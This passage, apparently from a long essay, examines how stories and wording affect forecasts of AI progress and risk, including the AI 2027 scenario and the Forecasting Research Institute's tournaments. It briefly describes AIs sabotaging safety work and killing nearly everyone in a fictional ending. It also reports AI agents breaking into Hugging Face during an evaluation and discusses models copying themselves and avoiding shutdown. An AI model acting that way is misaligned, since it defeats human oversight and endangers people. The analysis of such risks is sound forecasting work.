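Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' figure. That range allows for luck in who took part, but not for how the Institute asked the question. They also found that AI researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. We might expect the opposite if practice with small probabilities mainly taught people to give lower numbers. This is only slight evidence that experts are less affected, though, because people who are already worried presumably spend more time thinking about the risks.

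### Are stories moving the numbers?

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining such numbers only produces another baseless number. The wording effects are a good reason not to take any single figure literally, but they don't make the figures worthless, because an answer can depend heavily on wording and still respond to evidence. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, researchers as a whole expected machines that could do every task in 37 years. In 2023, even those given the wording that produces later dates expected them in 34 years.

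If swapping years for probabilities can double the expected wait, a vivid scenario could plausibly change it too. But none of these surveys tested that, because a list of years is no more like a story than a list of probabilities. Researchers could test it by giving some experts a dated scenario and others the same claims as a plain list, then asking everyone for a timeline.

The wording effects also don't show which way a story would push a forecast. Films about clever machines might lead people to expect them early, but tales of failed inventors might lead people to expect them late. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had also expected slower progress. Company leaders were almost the only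 people who were too optimistic, and only by a little. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that three years after the survey, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

If exciting stories were the main influence on these forecasts, we would expect most of them to have been too early. The failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were too early, but that is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date can fail only by being too early.

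## How accurate has AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, been?

Surveys of researchers collect only dates, while a scenario forecast places its date in a story made up of specific, dated events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario about AI. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, from mid-2025 until its machines far surpass people at every intellectual task at the end of 2027. It contains enough dates and figures for readers to check it against events.

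Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write AI 2027. His main collaborators were Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting program. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on the figures for computing power. Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts, and the team jokingly credits him with the fun parts of the story.

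### The plot and its date

In the story, OpenBrain's AIs speed up its work on algorithms by 50% in early 2026. China steals a more capable model, Agent-2, in February 2027, and by March its successor can outdo the best human programmers. The AIs gradually take over the research itself. When signs emerge that they are sabotaging safety work, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works. The authors thought the race ending more likely.

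AI 2027's authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but they didn't think it was more likely than not to arrive by the end of that year. If someone gives 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, with the rest spread over later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. When the scenario came out, the authors' median dates for a superhuman programmer ranged from 2028 to 2030. In a comment on Taylor Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a list of rival forecasts, Lifland described the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance that progress would be that fast or faster.

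Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028, but the team kept the plot's original dates. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. A story is much harder to update than a number, because changing the date of one event means rewriting everything that depends on it.

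### The curve behind the date

*AI 2027* bases its date for superhuman programming largely on the "time horizon", a measure developed by METR, an AI evaluator. METR estimates how long skilled people need for various programming tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. The forecast's curve starts at 30 minutes with a doubling time of four months, and each doubling is 15% easier than the last. A superhuman programmer needs a horizon of slightly more than a year.

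A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 12 doublings from half an hour. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, the 12 of them take

4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 23 months

Counting from April 2025, that gives March 2027, the date in the plot. If every doubling took four months, the 12 doublings would take 48 months and the date would be April 2029.

titotal, a pseudonymous critic who analyzed the model in detail, objected that this accelerating curve had little evidence behind it and did most of the work. One can see the problem by adding up all the doublings, however many there are. They take 4 / 0.15, or about 27 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by mid-2027 wherever it starts. Had AIs in 2025 been able to manage only one-minute tasks, the superhuman programmer would have arrived just two months later. With steady doublings, the delay would have been about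 20 months.

Lifland replies that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because an AI that beats the best people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. He also thinks someone who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't support 2027 over 2053. Lifland acknowledges that the shape of the curve is very hard to determine, and in his original model he gave accelerating and steady growth a 45% chance each. He accepted some of titotal's corrections and changed the model, but rejected the suggestion that such forecasting has little value.

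In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon, if any, corresponds to fully automated programming. The team now also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

### Benchmarks, revenue and research speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% after more data came in. These are some of the individual results:

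| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The grade depends on some debatable choices. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that reached superhuman programming in March 2027. But the team had published a graph that contained an error, and the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, while averaging by category gives a lower figure, which Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer even though it makes their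 scenario look less accurate.

A slower pace delays the rest of the plot. The authors calculate that at 65% of the forecast pace, the events the story sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028. Both ranges assume a constant pace, which neither the authors nor their critics expect.

One year of results doesn't show that adding a plot made the figures in *AI 2027* worse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which people gave forecasts without writing a story. They expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this score, and it missed by more. The survey respondents expected the AI companies' combined revenue to be about half what it was, whereas *AI 2027* came close.

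AI 2027's accuracy also depends on whether we grade the plot or its authors' beliefs. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman programmer was 2030, more than twice as far away as the plot's date of March 2027. Progress at 65% or 75% of the plot's pace would therefore be faster than Lifland expected, though this comparison is crude because he expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down in later years.

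In the scenario, the leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 and is valued at $2.5 trillion, and AI makes research on algorithms and software 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI. The last figure matters most because everything in the scenario's 2027 follows from AI speeding up its own development. It is also the hardest to observe from outside a company.

### Spies, hackers and the Pentagon

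Much of the plot isn't due yet. In the story, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and that month American officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain and decide it would be premature. China also starts merging its AI research in mid-2026 in the story, but no such merger has become public. In April, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) noted how little China had visibly done and treated this as evidence against China playing a major role.

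Other events happened earlier than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains AIs to write code, which also makes them good hackers, and in January 2027 the company decides not to release Agent-2. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The company attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and restricted the model to about 40 organizations.

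The resemblance is weaker elsewhere. In the scenario, new security rules lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire employees who sympathize with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the Defense Department's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its terms. A judge later blocked the order. In both cases the government treats safety concerns as disloyalty, but the scenario describes a few employees, whereas Anthropic was a whole company in open conflict with the Pentagon. Nobody had specified beforehand what would count as a match, so a sympathetic reader can find many.

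FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many of the story's details were right. It also isn't fully independent, because its forecasters contributed to the original timelines forecast. They were the most cautious contributors. Their median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman programmer was 2032, which the update moves to 2031.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to the scenario's authors, divides the scenario into 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure counts the first three groups as doing well, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the emerging and untestable predictions would raise the figure to 27 of 31, or 87%, while counting only confirmed predictions would lower it to 14 of 53, or 26%. The tracker also uses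 the authors' own grading as a reference point, so the two assessments aren't independent evidence.

An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that essentially all the events due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and concluded that events were about a month behind the scenario. But the scenario was only six months old by then, so five months' worth of predicted progress had taken six months, a pace of 83%. At that rate, an event due in December 2027 would slip to the middle of 2028.

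### An earlier test

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published a shorter story, "What 2026 Looks Like", describing each year up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that it got many things wrong but point out that it anticipated AI models reasoning step by step in text, export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says the story could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The story was wrong about AI-written propaganda, which Kokotajlo has since said was less effective than he feared.

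Alexander is praising a co-author, but the larger problem is selection. If 50 people had written such stories in 2021, each with a 5% chance of being impressively right by luck, there would have been a 92% chance of at least one success. We would now hear about that writer and have forgotten the others. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after his 2021 story appeared, and readers paid attention to *AI 2027* partly because of his record. Selection affects *AI 2027* less, because thousands of people were following it before anyone knew how it would turn out.

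### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a good deal since he started work on the scenario. These are the dates by which he saw a 50% chance of each milestone:

| When he gave the forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Human-level AI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Human-level AI | 2030 |
| January 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 |
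| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 |

Part of the delay came from a better model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated programming three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research in the meantime was lower. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. FutureSearch attributes this change to faster growth in METR's time horizon and the strong performance of new programming agents.

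The November update has the subtitle "Our timelines have shortened", and its main evidence is a METR report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. Without that extra help from AI, 0.18 of the additional 0.9 would remain, so AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to

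1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old one

Lifland and colleagues also estimate that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.7, which they calculate is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4%.

The estimate is less certain than the new dates suggest. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, AI would account for an increase of only 8%. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence for this.

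The authors' record gives little reason to suspect that they returned to 2027 because it was the date in their story. Forecasters attached to their story would probably not have spent 2025 publishing later and later dates, and the new evidence came from an outside evaluator, METR. If METR is right, the careful model of December 2025 was further off about research speed than the story it was meant to improve on. We should know by the end of 2027 whether the return to the original date was another overreaction.

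### Does vividness stand in for probability?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has complained that the scenario's vividness takes the place of probabilities. That is unfair if taken literally, because the website includes numerical forecasts beside the story and in several long supplements. But those numbers mostly concern dates and speeds. The race ending also requires the AIs to have particular goals, and Lifland recalls giving the goals in the plot a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Someone who reads only the story never learns how doubtful the authors were about those goals. The exact plot also requires the theft, the vote and everything else to happen, which makes it extremely improbable, as the authors would readily agree.

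The AI 2027 team defends concreteness partly because it exposes gaps that a vague forecast hides. Their best example comes from the slowdown ending. They first tried to write one in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes much longer than a few months. Lifland says they couldn't make it seem realistic, because it required more cooperation between the United States and China than the team could believe. That difficulty is easy to miss in a general claim such as "countries will coordinate if the danger becomes clear." Still, failing to imagine something isn't strong evidence against it. In the experiment by Sherman and colleagues, people who struggled to picture an illness thought they were less likely to catch it.

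Lifland also has an answer to readers who think the plot is too eventful. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chose the likeliest course would leave it out every month. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%

An uneventful story would therefore mislead readers about what the period will probably be like, even though any particular extraordinary event is unlikely. Lifland suspects that the team included too few such events. The argument for including some drama is good, but it doesn't help a writer decide which events to include, and a taste for spies or betrayals could influence that choice.

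Concrete predictions also prompt others to make their own. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* contradicts the scenario's claim that by July 2027 developers will need only a month to make video games of 2025 quality. He also expects that AI won't outperform most programmers or speed up software projects much. Lifland agreed with most of Lunt's list as a description of the median case, which fits, since his own median was years later than the plot. One item was that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to generate important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. If mathematics counts, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Alpöge, which Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, showed both men to be wrong more than a year before that date.

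Few people responded as fully as Lunt. The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the results were disappointing given how much attention *AI 2027* received.

### How much a good record proves

The scenario's success so far is only modest evidence for its ending. AI 2027 bases its forecast for 2025 and 2026 mainly on extending existing trends, and warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after that. Many people who reject the ending expected similar trends. Suppose a reader gives the scenario's account of 2027 a 20% chance of being roughly right. Suppose she also thinks a record this good had an 80% chance of occurring if that account is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. By Bayes's rule, her estimate rises from 20% to 25%.

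The number of successful predictions is weaker evidence for AI 2027 than it seems, because the predictions aren't independent. Faster progress in programming raises benchmark scores, revenue and hacking ability together. METR's finding about research speed could be much more informative than another benchmark result, because people who expect AI to remain an ordinary tool would not have predicted it. None of this evidence bears much on whether the AIs would have hostile goals, which separates a fast but manageable decade from AI 2027's "race" ending.

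Readers may also remember the plot and forget the uncertainty. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to keep readers from thinking they had expected human-level AI in 2027. Lifland says the title led people to focus on that year more than the team had anticipated. These are impressions, which a survey could test by asking readers months later what probability the authors had given. The November update makes it easy to repeat the same confusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are already treating full superintelligence that year "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility".

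## Does distrust of dramatic stories cause errors of its own?

Someone who has learned how stories inflate forecasts may start discounting any forecast that sounds like a story, which can do just as much harm. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 5% because the event sounds like science fiction adds 0.0225 to her expected Brier score, the same amount as one who says 35% because it would make a good plot.

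Bostrom's advice to lower one's credence in dramatic hypotheses suits people who overrate them, but anyone who has never overrated them would be correcting a mistake they didn't make. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during an evaluation. Four years earlier, this would have sounded like a film plot, and people who habitually discount such forecasts would have thought it less likely for that reason alone. One such event doesn't show that this habit makes forecasts worse overall, because the habit would also have led people to discount dramatic events that never happened, and nobody has counted those.

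A related habit is assuming that little will change. This works well on ordinary questions, where the status quo usually holds, so people with good forecasting records have some reason to trust it. They may then apply it to questions where it works badly.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how experienced forecasters treat a danger that sounds like science fiction. It ran from June to October and brought together 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change.

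In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interview the institute's research director about how the forecasting tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth stage each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, and the organizers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organizers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

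Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the final median estimates for disasters caused by AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
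| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But Karger says the two groups gave almost identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. This suggests that the gap doesn't come from experts exaggerating every remote danger or superforecasters dismissing every one. Millions of years of evidence provide a base rate for natural extinction. The large disagreements were about dangers that people create, which have no such record.

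Four months of argument brought the groups only slightly closer. Working alone, the superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the AI experts had put it at 6%. By the end the figures were 0.38% and 3%, so the gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 and the ratio from 12 to about 8. Even this change may not be due to persuasion, because news about AI could have moved the experts. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger agrees that this makes changes of mind hard to measure.

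Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate is more damaging to the worried side than the difference between near and distant forecasts, because someone can consistently expect AI to be unremarkable in 2024 and deadly in 2060. The explanation also applies to the superforecasters, whose forecasts for 2100 won't embarrass them either.

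Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't real. If many others declined for that reason, superforecasters as a whole may have been even less worried than those who took part.

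### Did the skeptics dismiss it as science fiction?

They mostly gave other reasons. Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult. One pointed out that the world's uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Others expected armies to fight back, or governments to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Someone could make these arguments about how a disaster would work without distrusting dramatic stories.

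Suspicion of hype also contributed. Teams mentioned earlier predictions of human-level AI that had failed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalls that many others thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. That is an outside view, with past promises about AI as the reference class. It was a reasonable place to start in 2022, but it could also become an excuse for not looking closely at what the new models could do. McCluskey says he couldn't get people to look closely enough.

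One team in the tournament warned that the "strange nature of the threat" might lead people to discount it. Another forecaster treated fiction as a useful warning, and worried that militaries outside the West might not have taken *The Terminator* and *WarGames* to heart. The tournament didn't measure how much either attitude affected the forecasts.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the first results. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four were about AI's performance on tests, and these are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

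| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, in July 2025. As a yes-or-no forecast, 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and 8.6% gets 0.84, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. A single miss doesn't prove much, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not four times as strong, because a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused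 them all.

Distrust of drama can't be the main cause of this mistake, because the superforecasters also underestimated AI's rising score on a reading test, which isn't dramatic. They seem instead to have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Spending on AI may be another example. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. Karger said in September 2024 that he expected both to prove too low.

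The same forecasters expected too much progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and again the experts were further off. Specialists may simply expect more from the technologies they study, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

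Across all resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended the current trend. The two formulas give similar answers on many questions, but they can differ widely on AI. Suppose the best score on a test is 50% and has been rising by 10 points a year. For three years from now, the first formula gives 50% and the second gives 80%. A forecaster who wants to assume that nothing unusual will happen has to choose between them, and if she chooses the trend, she may soon be predicting something that sounds like science fiction.

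### Have forecasters learned from this?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, a survey that the institute repeats over three years. The vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies have said about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the round that included this question, between August 18 and September 15, 2025.

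It happened within about a year. Alexander mentions in his October 2026 letter to Pinker that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list.

A forecast of 60% looks good when the event occurs, but this one hides a large error about timing. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years would mean

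1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%

a year. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving should have given the first year even less. The experts were therefore right that it would probably happen and, on average, badly wrong about when.

LEAP's forecasters have since moved in the direction of the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026, in which panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who had also answered the previous summer, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

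Superforecasters no longer look more cautious than experts about AI timelines. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outdoes most professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The definitions and participants differ, so we can't conclude that superforecasters moved their forecast 13 years earlier. But the LEAP result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they always expect the status quo to continue.

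Their short-range forecasts may still be too low. In the same round, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the panel had expected by December had happened by May.

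LEAP asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, and that agreement might come later than AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, over how it presented a question about other people's judgments.

### One skeptic's record

Alexander accuses Pinker of a longer run of bad predictions. He says Pinker already doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 both joined a debate about simple questions that language models got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander predicted that later models would get them right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 soon answered them correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive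 in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

The trophy prediction, as Alexander describes it, was wrong. The 2023 remark is less damning than he makes it sound, because a technology can improve a great deal without improving exponentially. Test scores can't grow exponentially for long, since they can't exceed 100%. But METR's time horizon has doubled several times since then, and by that measure Pinker's doubt looks mistaken.

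Alexander chose these quotations during a dispute, and they cover only one man's record. Armstrong and Sotala's collection contains many failed predictions by people who expected too much. It's also unclear whether Pinker went wrong because he distrusts dramatic stories. The reason he gave was a theory that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing, which could have led him to a bad forecast even if he had no dislike of science fiction.

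### From capability to catastrophe

Even if skeptics underestimated what AI could do, they may not have underestimated the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute tested part of this and found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. If people who are right about the near future also see further ahead, the more accurate participants should have leaned one way on long-range risk. The result covers only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, but it supports neither side.

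Splitting the estimate in two helps explain why. The chance of an AI catastrophe is roughly the chance that very capable AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. Better test scores bear mainly on the first number. After the 2022 tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' answers therefore imply that if they were badly wrong about AI progress, they should more than quadruple their estimate. But the experts would raise theirs too, and it would still be six times as high.

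The superforecasters' answers don't quite fit together. Their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, which implies they thought one would probably arrive by 2070. With a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives, the overall chance should be at least 0.5%, more than double what they gave. The two questions defined advanced AI differently, and a group's median answers can be inconsistent even if each person's answers are consistent. Still, some forecasters may have accepted that the technology was coming and then forgotten about it when they estimated the danger, an easy mistake for anyone who finds AI catastrophe too strange to take seriously.

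Even the first number doesn't follow directly from test scores. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but explains that the two forecasts needn't go together. Ege Erdil of Mechanize expects human-level AI to take decades largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, so he could forecast every score correctly and still keep his long timeline.

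A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities therefore has some reason to revise her estimate of the danger, particularly if faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But to justify going from 0.38% to 20%, she would also need to change her mind about what happens after very capable AI exists.

### Why the two camps disagree

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute arranged an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with 11 people who were worried about AI. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell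 from 25% to 20%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary of the worried group's case left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the worried group had put first in its own summary. This claim changes the estimate a lot. If disaster requires five steps that are each 80% likely, its probability is 33%, but if survival requires five such steps, the probability of disaster is 67%.

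The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. If a catastrophe requires such AI, being certain of its arrival would have raised the skeptics' estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

The worried group and the skeptics disagreed about how soon AI would matter. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. So the skeptics can't have been dismissing the whole idea of an AI disaster as science fiction, but they expected any such disaster to take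 centuries.

Part of that difference comes from the choice of reference class. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans reached new continents. Both are outside views, and neither is obviously right. The skeptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. That is a sensible precaution against the errors in the Linda and Poland experiments, but it would also lead someone to reject a long argument that was correct. The institute lists the role of different "stories" about AI's development as a subject for future research, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gap comes from storytelling.

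The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points on average. Whether their peers would change their minds was also highly informative for both groups, which suggests that people on each side rely on one another's judgment.

The skeptics did name evidence that would move them. If METR or a similar body concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. They gave this about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting. For their numbers to be consistent, their estimate if it *didn't* happen would have to be

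(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't by itself settle whether agents could survive an attempt to shut them down, because they can attack a website without that ability. But the break-in is similar enough that a skeptic who put the chance at 1% in 2023 should reconsider that figure, even if the event sounds like a film.

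## Do AI systems that make forecasts share these biases?

AI systems now make forecasts, and they learned mostly from text that people wrote, including novels and film scripts. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within five minutes, and for $8, it returned an estimate of 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival company's system returned 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%.

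FutureSearch's system explained its low forecast by listing conditions that all had to hold. Someone had to find a treatment that works against more than 200 viruses, bring it to market in time, and persuade people to use it against a mild illness. The system treated each extra condition as making the outcome less likely, whereas extra detail made people more confident in the Linda experiment. However, a written explanation may not show how a system arrived at its forecast, and one question isn't enough to tell whether its forecasts are accurate.

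### How accurate are they?

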